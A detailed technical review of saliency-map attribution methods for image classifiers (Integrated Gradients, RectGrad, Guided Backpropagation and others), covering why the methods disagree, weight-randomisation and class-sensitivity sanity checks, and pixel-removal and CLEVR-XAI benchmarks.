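With $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, C is $115,000. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an additional dollar should go into x₂. Gradient × Input attributes $105,000 to x₁ and $10,000 to x₂, so most of the total comes from x₁. Both rankings are correct, although their correlation is −1.

Ancona and colleagues analysed five global attribution methods: Gradient × Input, IG, DeepLIFT, a version of LRP, and removing one feature at a time. With a zero baseline, all five give the same attributions for a linear model like this one. They were also equivalent in practice on a shallow film-review classifier that behaved almost linearly.

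Gradient × Input and IG also coincide in a ReLU network without biases if the baseline is zero. Shrinking the input then shrinks every activation by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the image, and the gradient stays constant. In a ReLU network with biases, any difference between the two methods at this baseline must therefore come from the biases.

Even without biases, removing one feature at a time can give different results from Gradient × Input and IG. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), both methods give (2, −1), but removing x₁ lowers the output by only 1 because the ReLU cannot go below zero.

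Ancona and colleagues found a similar difference on an image of a handwritten zero. IG gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle, whereas removing one pixel at a time did not. When they deleted pixels in the order given by each map, the single-pixel order changed the score faster at first, but the IG order had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. They conclude that single-pixel removal better describes each pixel in isolation and that IG better describes the effect of many pixels together. For example, if the score is min(1, x₁ + x₂) and both inputs are 1, removing either input changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 1, and IG assigns each input 0.5.

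### How much comes from multiplying by the pixel values?

Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data suggest that multiplying by the input matters a great deal. On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with IG, but the methods that multiplied by the input disagreed strongly with those that did not. The methods divide the same way on the brain-scan models.

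Multiplying by the pixel values cannot explain all the disagreement on photographs, because Krishna and colleagues also report high disagreement there between methods that both use this step or both leave it out. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad both leave it out, so they more likely disagree because the gradient changes rapidly with small changes to the image.

Differences in sign may also have contributed to the figure of 0.001. Suppose two methods find the same gradients, (4, 2, −1, −3), and one multiplies them by the pixels' differences from a grey baseline, (1, −1, 1, −1). The result is (4, −2, −1, 3), which has a rank correlation of 0.2 with the original. If both maps show absolute values, the correlation is 1. Krishna and colleagues rank features by absolute value for the top-k measures, but their definition of rank correlation doesn't specify whether the values are signed or absolute.

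Multiplying gradients by the input can also create agreement between maps. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes the input as a filter that does not depend on the model. Two gradient maps with the values (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) rank four pixels in opposite orders. After multiplication by an image with the values (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0), they become (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0) and (3.6, 0.9, 0.2, 0), which rank the pixels in the same order.

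### Negative evidence and display choices

None of these studies isolates the effect of discarding negative values or changing how a map is displayed. A calculation gives an idea of the possible size. Take two identical maps without ties, with values spread evenly around zero, and alter one of them:

| Change to one map | Rank correlation with the unaltered map |
|---|---|
| Cap the highest 1% of values | Above 0.999 |
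| Set all negative values to zero | 0.94 |
| Set all but the highest 5% of values to zero | 0.38 |
| Take absolute values | 0 |

The first three results follow from the formula √(1 − t³), where t is the share of pixels tied at one end of the ranking. Setting negative values to zero in a finished map therefore lowers rank correlation only slightly. Rectified methods can differ from the gradient by much more, because blocking signals inside the network also changes the values of the remaining pixels.

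The result for the highest 5 per cent matters for any future comparison of RectGrad with IG, because rank correlation can be low even when the two maps highlight the same pixels. If a RectGrad map is zero at 95 per cent of the pixels and marks exactly the same top 5 per cent as a full IG map, their top-5-per-cent overlap is 1, but their rank correlation cannot exceed about 0.38.

Taking absolute values can also turn agreement between maps into disagreement. For the earlier score 3 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃, IG gave a black, a grey and a white pixel attributions of (0, −0.5, −1) with a black baseline and (1, 0.5, 0) with a white one. The two maps rank the pixels identically when the signs are kept, but in reverse order when they are dropped. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of all their maps before scoring them, which puts the methods on a common scale but removes the distinction between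 evidence for and against a class.

Capping extreme values barely affects the ranking, but it can make a map look very different. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which compares attribution methods on a vision transformer, scales positive and negative values separately in its displayed maps, dividing each sign by its own 99th percentile and capping the result. Faint negative evidence can therefore look as strong as the positive evidence. The paper's test scores use absolute values instead, so readers see a different version of each map from the one tested.

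The way researchers combine colour channels can also change how pixels rank. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute derivative of the three channels, while Kim and colleagues summed the channels. If one pixel has channel values of (3, −3, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1), the first pixel ranks higher under the maximum rule, by 3 to 1, but lower under the sum, by 0 to 3. Maps from different methods are comparable only if the researchers combined the channels in the same way.

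### What can agreement and disagreement show?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces disagreement to differences in how methods define an absent feature, which reference, path and perturbations they use, and what quantity they pass back through the network. Two maps that differ in these choices can both be correct. Disagreement is better evidence of an error when both methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity. For example, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well, but the two diverged on a text network that multiplies features together. This disagreement exposed a failure in DeepLIFT, whose attributions don't satisfy completeness in such networks.

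Agreement is weak evidence that a map is right, because both maps may reflect the same structure in the image. Training can also produce agreement, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the level of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control this way. Since the global methods coincide on linear models, a network could reach agreement partly by becoming more linear. Its maps would then explain a different network from the original, as they do after adversarial training.

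The same method can also give different maps for different networks. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from several architectures that predict how authentic an image looks. The average rank correlations between architectures were low to moderate, with strong agreement on some images and little on others. If maps from two papers differ, the networks may therefore be the cause, rather than the methods.

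### How do practitioners choose?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of them, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said methods disagreed if they gave different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs, but 24 did not consider the methods' numerical values directly comparable.

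In a separate online study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations for a COMPAS prediction. In 68 per cent of responses, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When choosing which explanation to rely on, they often cited a method's theory or publication date (33 per cent) or a better match with their intuition (32 per cent), neither of which establishes what a method measures.

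Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements at work (86 per cent) described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve them. With so few participants, this is a rough indication at best. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model. One participant in the comparison task declined to pick a method, saying the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or a description of the model's local behaviour.

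## Do the maps change when the explained class or the network's weights change?

A saliency map should explain why a particular network gave a particular class its score, so it should change if the user asks about a different class or if the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Researchers can test both without knowing what the correct map looks like, which matters because different methods produce such different maps for the same photograph. The rectified methods do badly on both tests. For Integrated Gradients (IG), the result of the weight test depends on whether the map keeps its minus signs.

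### Resetting the weights from the top down

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the weight randomisation test. They computed a map for an image, reset the layer that produces the class scores to random weights, and computed the map again. They then reset the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. In another version, they reset a single layer and kept the rest. They mainly tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they reset in 17 steps, and small networks trained on handwritten digits or clothing images.

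They used four measures to compare each new map with the original:

- rank correlation of the signed values
- rank correlation of the absolute values
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the average, the contrast and the pattern of small windows in two images
- the correlation between the maps' HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients), which record the directions of the edges in each part of an image

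Random-noise maps compared with real maps scored within 0.005 of zero on all four measures, so a clearly higher score means that part of the original map remains.

When Adebayo and colleagues reset layers of trained networks to random weights, the plain gradient maps changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change in any of the networks, however many layers they reset. For an Inception v4 network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. Nie and colleagues had likewise found that the top layers of VGG-16 hardly affected these maps.

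On Inception v3, IG and Gradient × Input maps still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The maps also stayed similar to the originals when compared by SSIM, HOG features and the ranking of absolute values. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The same pixels still had large values, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were now random.

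Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on the training data. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, although it did no better than chance on new images. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. In the IG maps, many values changed sign but the shape of the digit remained, so an analyst could mistake the map for a legitimate explanation.

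### Minus signs and black pixels

In an earlier workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, that paper, traced the similarity of the IG maps to two choices in the comparison. One was to drop the minus signs. A made-up image with four pixels and a black baseline shows the effect:

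| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| IG, trained network | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average gradient, random network | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| IG, random network | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The two integrated gradients maps have a rank correlation of 0.2. Without their signs, both maps are copies of the image, so the correlation is 1.

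The other choice was to include black pixels. About 80 per cent of a typical image of a handwritten digit is black, and IG with a black baseline gives those pixels zero attribution whatever the network. If a share t of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute values are unrelated, the rank correlation is

ρ = 3t / (1 + t + t²)

This is 0.86 for t = 0.5 and 0.98 for t = 0.8, so any two networks would seem to agree closely. With signed values, the shared zeros fall in the middle of both rankings and don't inflate the agreement.

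Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits. The signed correlation fell to zero. When they took absolute values and left out the black pixels, the correlation levelled off at around 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. They got nearly the same correlation, 0.424, by multiplying the digits by pairs of random gradients, so the remaining similarity comes from the brightness of the image.

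This answers the claim that IG attributions ignore the weights. It is a weaker answer for someone looking at an ordinary IG map, which often shows both positive and negative values as bright pixels. Displays also rescale every map, which hides the fact that the sum of the attributions approached zero as Sundararajan and Taly reset more layers. They agree that people look at the picture rather than the numbers, and that developing better displays will take more work.

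### Same image, different class

Changing the explained class tests a map without breaking the network, as replacing the weights does. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) calculated the rank correlation between maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, using the classifier VGG16 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one example, the classes were a breed of corgi and the black widow spider. They argue that the correlation should be close to zero, because the lowest-scoring class is not in the photograph and its map should be uninformative. For Guided Backpropagation, it was close to 1.

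Zero correlation is a debatable target, though, because features that suggest a corgi may also count against a spider. Rebuffi and colleagues found negative correlations for several methods, including the plain gradient with its colour channels summed. They attribute these to opposing relationships that the network has learned between classes.

Khakzar and colleagues applied the measure to RectGrad, also on VGG-16, with photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. They correlated the maps' HOG features instead of the pixel values. To find out whether blocking negative signals was responsible, they tested a version of RectGrad that passes a signal if the absolute value of activation times gradient exceeds the threshold.

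They then used a pointing game on photographs with several classes of object. In the ordinary game, a method makes a map for each class in the photograph and scores a hit if the map's highest value falls on an object of that class. In the restricted game, it makes one map, for the highest-scoring class, and the researchers check that map against every class in the photograph.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the network gives "dog" the higher score. A method that points to the dog when explaining "dog" and to the cat when explaining "cat" gets two hits out of two in the ordinary game but only one in the restricted game. A method that always points to the dog gets one out of two in both. A drop in accuracy from the ordinary game to the restricted one therefore suggests that the maps for different classes point to different objects.

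| Method | Similarity of maps for highest and lowest class | Pointing game | Restricted game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| RectGrad, absolute threshold | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |

Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad each lost only 1.2 percentage points in the restricted game, so they mostly pointed to the same place whichever class Khakzar and colleagues chose to explain. The absolute threshold made RectGrad more class sensitive and better at finding the right object. Kim and colleagues had rejected a similar rule because its maps looked worse on their sample images.

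In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Khakzar and colleagues also reset VGG-16's weights from the top down. RectGrad maps were as insensitive to this as Guided Backpropagation maps, but maps from the version with the absolute threshold did change. Both versions use a threshold and multiply by the activation, but only standard RectGrad discards negative signals, which is good evidence that discarding them causes the insensitivity.

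Plain gradients do better than the rectified methods, but not well. Their accuracy fell by 7.6 points in the restricted game, compared with 25.2 for Grad-CAM, and Khakzar and colleagues caution that plain gradients also look class-insensitive on many images. Earlier papers disagree. Nie and colleagues found that the plain gradient map changed greatly with the class, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues cite an older paper that found plain gradients as insensitive as DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation.

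Part of the similarity may come from the component that all the logits can share, which Srinivas and Fleuret warned about. This component cancels in the difference between two logits, so maps of that difference would show how much it contributes.

The figure of 0.44 could also overstate the similarity, because HOG features usually ignore which side of an edge is brighter, so a map and its negative have the same features. If every pixel counted for one class exactly as much as it counted against the other, the two gradient maps would be opposites but would have a similarity of 1. This doesn't fully explain the rectified methods' insensitivity to class, since their results in the pointing game also barely depended on it.

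Neither paper tested IG with different classes. IG maps for two classes share the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), so their absolute values would look somewhat alike even if the average gradients were unrelated. In Sundararajan and Taly's calculation for handwritten digits, this factor alone produced a correlation of 0.42.

### Why did RectGrad seem class sensitive?

Kim and colleagues based their claim that RectGrad is class sensitive on slightly altered images that the network assigned to another class. They altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount, here 0.01, in the direction that raises the loss. They judged the changes in the maps by eye.

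The alterations also change the activations inside the network, and a made-up example shows how a map can respond to those without depending on the class. Let

h = 5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₃)

and let the scores be h for class A and 2h − 0.2 for class B. The attack lowers every input by 0.01:

| Image | Predicted class | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.505, 0.5, 0.2) | B | (5, 5, 1) | (10, 10, 2) |
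| (0.495, 0.49, 0.19) | A | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |

These maps are the same for plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation because no signal is negative. On either image, the maps for A and B are identical after rescaling. The map for B on the original image differs greatly from the map for A on the altered one only because the attack switched off the first ReLU.

RectGrad can also react to small alterations because a unit close to the threshold can start or stop passing its signal when its activation changes slightly. Khakzar and colleagues kept the image and all the activations fixed, so only the signal from the top of the network could change their maps. Their score of 0.99 is therefore stronger evidence than the adversarial pairs. It also fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that unrelated signals sent back from a late layer end up in nearly the same direction under RectGrad. Kim and colleagues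 used a different ImageNet classifier, Inception V4, and a fixed-image test on that network could still give a different result.

### Does the choice of task decide the result?

A map can be correct even if it changes little when the network's weights are randomized. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network may respond to it almost as strongly as a trained one, and a correct map would highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that this confounds the weight-randomization test. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, because they usually show one centred object that matches the label.

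Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to recognise the added shape, if any, and another to recognise the digit, each with 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, they paired two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They fine-tuned the classifier ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77 per cent accuracy.

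In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for one with random weights. Guided Backpropagation also passed the randomization test on ordinary digits when the trained network had learned to detect whether the bottom half of an image was missing. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients, and that passing it may be too weak a requirement to separate methods.

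Their experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. But their evidence is example maps, and each comparison is between different networks, so it doesn't show that the map for a single network would change if the explained class changed from espresso to baboon. The result is consistent with Nie and colleagues' account of image recovery, since trained filters remove patches that activate nothing, and a network trained to ignore the baboon may have such filters.

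### What survives random weights, and what noise hides

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that even a perfect map should change only partly when the upper layers are randomized and the lower layers keep their trained weights. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, whether trained or random, so the pixel should stay dark in the map. In one of their examples, the surface of a lake remained irrelevant for this reason.

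Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, the strong ones are ten times as large, and all the weights are random with mean zero. When the weighted sum of the strong activations is positive, the weighted sum of the weak ones equals or exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time. Regions with strong activations are therefore likely to dominate the map both before and after the reset. This calculation applies to a single unit, but Binder and colleagues saw the same tendency in maps from whole networks.

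Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry activations past the reset layer. When Binder and colleagues reset one late convolutional layer in ResNet-34, the logits remained significantly correlated with the original ones. The network had changed only a little, so an accurate map would not have changed completely.

Conversely, noise can improve a method's score. SSIM depends on how much two maps vary together, so maps of independent noise score close to zero, the best possible result. A method that ignores the weights could therefore seem to pass if each of its maps contained enough fresh noise. Plain gradients may score well partly because they are noisy. Binder and colleagues therefore accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map, but not as a way to rank methods that pass. They questioned the test because Guided Backpropagation, which does so badly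 on it, beat plain gradients and IG in another test that blurs the highest-ranked regions.

These arguments are much weaker once the bottom layer has also been reset. The network then has no trained features that could keep a pixel dark, yet the Guided Backpropagation maps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments still looked the same. The arguments also don't apply when only the explained class changes, because the weights stay the same.

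### Later versions of the test

Researchers still use the test, with adjustments. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists versions that reset all the weights at once, one layer at a time, or from the bottom up. A 2024 version by Hedström and colleagues averages over noisy copies of the input to make the results more stable.

*Playing the network backward* omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections. It instead reports absolute rank correlation and HOG similarity after a complete reset of the network's weights. This helps little, because random noise also scores near zero on those measures, and neither distinguishes positive from negative attributions.

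*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections and uses the test as one diagnostic among several. It resets only the last three layers of VGG16. The maps from SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines, hardly changed, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. The convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so this result shows that the class-specific layers barely affect the map, but not that the map is independent of training.

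Whether a map appears to change can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a vision transformer for medical images, compares maps before and after a complete reset of the network's weights. For the network's built-in explanation, the cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but rank the pixels in opposite orders. IG had the lowest cosine similarity of the methods in the paper, at 0.628.

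### What a pass or a failure supports

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, because an uninformative method can pass them. For example, a method could reverse the pixel ranking of a plain gradient map, so that the least influential pixel comes first. Reversing both maps in a comparison leaves their rank correlation unchanged, so this method passes whenever the plain gradient does. Passing shows only that the weights or the class affect the map, not that the map marks the right pixels.

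A failure is more informative, but only for uses that require the map to change with the weights or class being tested. An engineer can't use a map that is the same for a trained and a random network to find out what the network learned wrongly. A map that is the same for every class can't explain why the network classified an image as a corgi rather than a spider. Such a map may still show which image structures the lower layers respond to. Adebayo and colleagues likewise present their tests as a way to rule out a method for particular tasks, not as a verdict on existing methods.

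A user comparing IG maps for two classes or two versions of a network should look at signed attributions, with positive and negative values in different colours and both maps on the same scale. An unsigned map can look nearly the same after the attributions change sign.

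## Which maps mark the pixels the classifier relies on?

A map that changes when the network's weights change may still mark the wrong pixels. To check, researchers mainly either delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much worse the classifier does, or use images in which they know where the important pixels are. Integrated Gradients (IG) does better than plain gradients in most of these tests, and RectGrad does better than both in the removal tests that its designers ran. But the ranking of the methods can change with IG's baseline, the treatment of negative values and the size of the object.

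### Deleting pixels from a trained classifier

Deletion and insertion tests, which several of the earlier comparisons used, replace or restore pixels in order of rank, highest first, and track the class score. The replacement is usually a plain colour or a blurred version of the image. Researchers often subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so that a higher result is better. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, add that such a test should ideally include a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find as reference points.

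In the Spectral IG paper, Kim and colleagues ran both tests on three datasets with three networks each. IG scored higher than Gradient × Input in all nine combinations, for example 0.159 against 0.104 on ImageNet with ResNet18. Since Gradient × Input is IG with a single step and a zero baseline, IG's higher scores most likely come from averaging the gradient along the path.

These tests give the classifier half-deleted photographs, which it never saw in training. This weakness led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms. Suppose a score adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, as a network that looks for stripes might. A plain white row of pixels scores 0. Blackening one pixel in the middle creates two edges and raises the score to 2, even though the row had no stripes to remove. Blurred replacements create fewer sharp edges, but they leave colours and broad shapes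 that the classifier can still use.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) compares older methods with a new one, Reveal-IG. IG computes gradients at single images along a line, whereas Reveal-IG uses batches of noisy images. It starts with random noise around the average colour, moves towards the photograph while reducing the noise, and divides the change in the average score at each stage among the pixels. Because a little noise remains at the end, the attributions account for the average score of slightly noisy copies, not the score of the photograph itself. Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 0.165 for IG.

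Murphy and Shrestha used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and the same blurred replacement for every method. They ranked the pixels once by absolute value and once by positive values only. The table shows insertion minus deletion for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Method | ResNet-50, absolute | ResNet-50, positive | ViT-B/16, absolute | ViT-B/16, positive |
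|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.225 | 0.243 |
| Blur-IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

A random order would score about zero here. Restoring a random 30 per cent of the pixels produces the same kind of image as deleting a random 70 per cent, so the areas under the two curves are equal on average. On ResNet-50, the positive values of the plain gradient score 0.004, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.004, which is barely better than chance.

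SmoothGrad beats IG when the ranking uses absolute values and loses when it uses positive values. To see why, suppose a pixel has a gradient of −1, a value of 0.2 and a blurred replacement of 0.6. Restoring the pixel lowers its value by 0.4 and so raises the score by 0.4. The pixel therefore supports the class, but SmoothGrad gives it a negative value and ranks it last for support. IG with a grey baseline of 0.5 multiplies −1 by 0.2 − 0.5 and gives it +0.3. Multiplying by the difference from the baseline hides pixels close to the baseline, but it also makes the sign indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

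This may resolve an apparent conflict with the experiments of Myana and colleagues, in which IG beat SmoothGrad on all three removal tests with all six networks. On ResNet101, for example, IG scored 0.395 on insertion and SmoothGrad scored 0.183. Myana and colleagues restored and deleted pixels in descending order of attribution. If that order keeps the signs, pixels with negative attributions come last, and the result agrees with the positive-only ranking.

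Murphy and Shrestha also removed random groups of pixels and tested whether the sum of a group's signed attributions predicted the change in the logit. On ResNet-50, the correlation was −0.004 for plain gradients, −0.001 for SmoothGrad, 0.020 for IG and 0.080 for Reveal-IG. Reveal-IG did much better than the others, but its correlation still accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Users therefore cannot reliably predict the effect of removing an arbitrary group of pixels by adding up the attributions in any of these maps.

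### Retraining after the removal

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and colleagues, deals with the unfamiliar images by training a new network on images altered in the same way. The researcher computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each with a constant colour, and trains the network from scratch on the altered training images. Since the altered test images resemble the ones used in training, low accuracy on them probably means that the replaced pixels held information about the class. Keep-and-retrain (KAR) instead replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, and accuracy should then stay high.

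According to Arras and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to object classification datasets such as ImageNet and concluded that plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and IG were no better than, or about equal to, a random ranking.

In the RectGrad paper, Kim and colleagues ran both tests on CIFAR-10. They deleted 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels and averaged the accuracy of three retrained networks at each level. The ROAR score is the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy. The KAR score is the area above the curve, so lower is better in both columns.

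| Ranking | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| IG | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The two random scores add up to 1 because the pixels at the top of a random ranking are as useful, on average, as those at the bottom. Subtracting the KAR scores from 1 gives an average accuracy of about 66 per cent for images that keep the pixels RectGrad ranks highest, 58 per cent for IG and 55 per cent for plain gradients.

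The ROAR scores are much closer together. RectGrad leads IG by 0.4 percentage points and Gradient × Input by 0.2, and the table has no error bars. If the accuracy of a retrained network varied by one percentage point from run to run, the standard error of the difference between two methods, each averaged over 15 networks, would be about 0.4 points. Chance could then easily explain RectGrad's ROAR lead over IG, but not its 8-point KAR lead. Plain gradients are no better than random in either test, which fits their near-zero scores in the removal tests without retraining.

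ROAR has difficulty separating methods partly because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Even with random deletions, average accuracy was about 56 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for the intact images. KAR results are complicated for a different reason, which is that Kim and colleagues also thresholded the other methods' finished maps. In the visual comparison, they kept only the highest 5 per cent of values. If they did the same here, the remaining 95 per cent of pixels were tied at zero, and KAR chose arbitrarily which of them to delete at every level up to 90 per cent. That would have discarded any information in an IG map's fainter values about which pixels to keep.

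The network was also small, with four convolutional layers, and the images were only 32 pixels wide. The KAR result is the best evidence for RectGrad, but it comes from the method's designers and was measured on only one classifier.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each reveal the class completely, and the original network uses only x₁. A correct map marks x₁ alone. Once the researcher deletes x₁, the new network learns to use x₂ and classifies every image correctly, so the correct map scores no better than one that marked an irrelevant pixel. ROAR therefore measures how much a retrained network can learn about the class from the remaining pixels. Arras and colleagues similarly object that the test examines a different model and different data from those the map was meant to explain.

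### What the outline of the deleted region gives away

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the region that was removed. Suppose the task is to tell circles from squares and a map marks every pixel of the object. Painting those pixels grey leaves a grey circle or a grey square, so the retrained network can still classify every image. The map would then get the worst ROAR score even though it marked the object exactly.

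In KAR, the leak improves the method's score. A useless method could keep a patch in the top left corner of every cat photograph and one in the top right corner of every dog photograph. Even if both patches showed only sky, the new network could tell cats from dogs by the position of the patch. A saliency method can gain a similar but less obvious advantage if the pattern of pixels it marks depends on the class.

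RectGrad keeps pixels along the outlines and markings of objects, which may explain some of its KAR lead. But Guided Backpropagation also produces outlines, and its score in the same test was close to random. Unless thresholding substantially changed Guided Backpropagation's maps, outlines alone don't explain the difference.

ROAD, a later removal test, reduces the leak by filling the gaps with estimated values. In the Spectral IG paper, Kim and colleagues used ROAD on ImageNet because the usual insertion and deletion tests can also leak information through the shape of the mask. Spectral IG scored best on all three networks (0.267 on ResNet18, 0.301 on VGG16 and 0.310 on InceptionV3), and Blur-IG came second on each. These two methods had also led the paper's ordinary insertion and deletion tests on ImageNet, so the leak probably doesn't explain their lead in those tests.

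They also ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. With half the pixels deleted in Spectral IG's order, a new network reached only about 30 per cent accuracy, well below the figure for any other method. ROAR can therefore show large differences between at least some methods. But part of such a difference could come from the shapes of the holes, because less recognisable shapes also leave the new network less to learn from.

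### Questions about one object in a scene

CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of Arras and colleagues, tests maps without altering the images or the network. It pairs computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects on a plain grey surface with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because a program draws each scene, the researchers know which pixels belong to the sphere and can check whether a map highlights them. The target is often small, can be anywhere and may be partly behind another object, so a map is less likely to hit it by luck than in an ordinary photograph, where the object tends to be large and central.

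The network they explained processes the image with four convolutional layers, combines the features of every pair of locations with the question, and picks one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2 per cent of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and they tested the maps only on correct answers.

They used two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the target. Rank accuracy is the share of the n brightest pixels that lie on the target, where n is the number of pixels in the target. Suppose the target has two pixels with values of 8 and 1, and the rest of the image has one pixel with a value of 2 and zeros elsewhere. Mass accuracy is then 9/11, or 0.82. The two brightest pixels are 8 and 2, and only the first is on the target, so rank accuracy is 0.5.

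| Method | Mass, all targets | Rank, all targets | Mass, large targets | Rank, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, average-colour baseline | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

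Both corrections improve on the plain gradient across all targets combined. On targets larger than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient has the highest mass accuracy of these methods, but it still ranks pixels less well than IG or Guided Backpropagation. Its mass accuracy also varies a lot from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) did best overall, with 0.85 for mass and 0.72 for rank. Samek helped invent LRP, so the benchmark is not independent of that method. It has no such connection to IG or the rectified methods.

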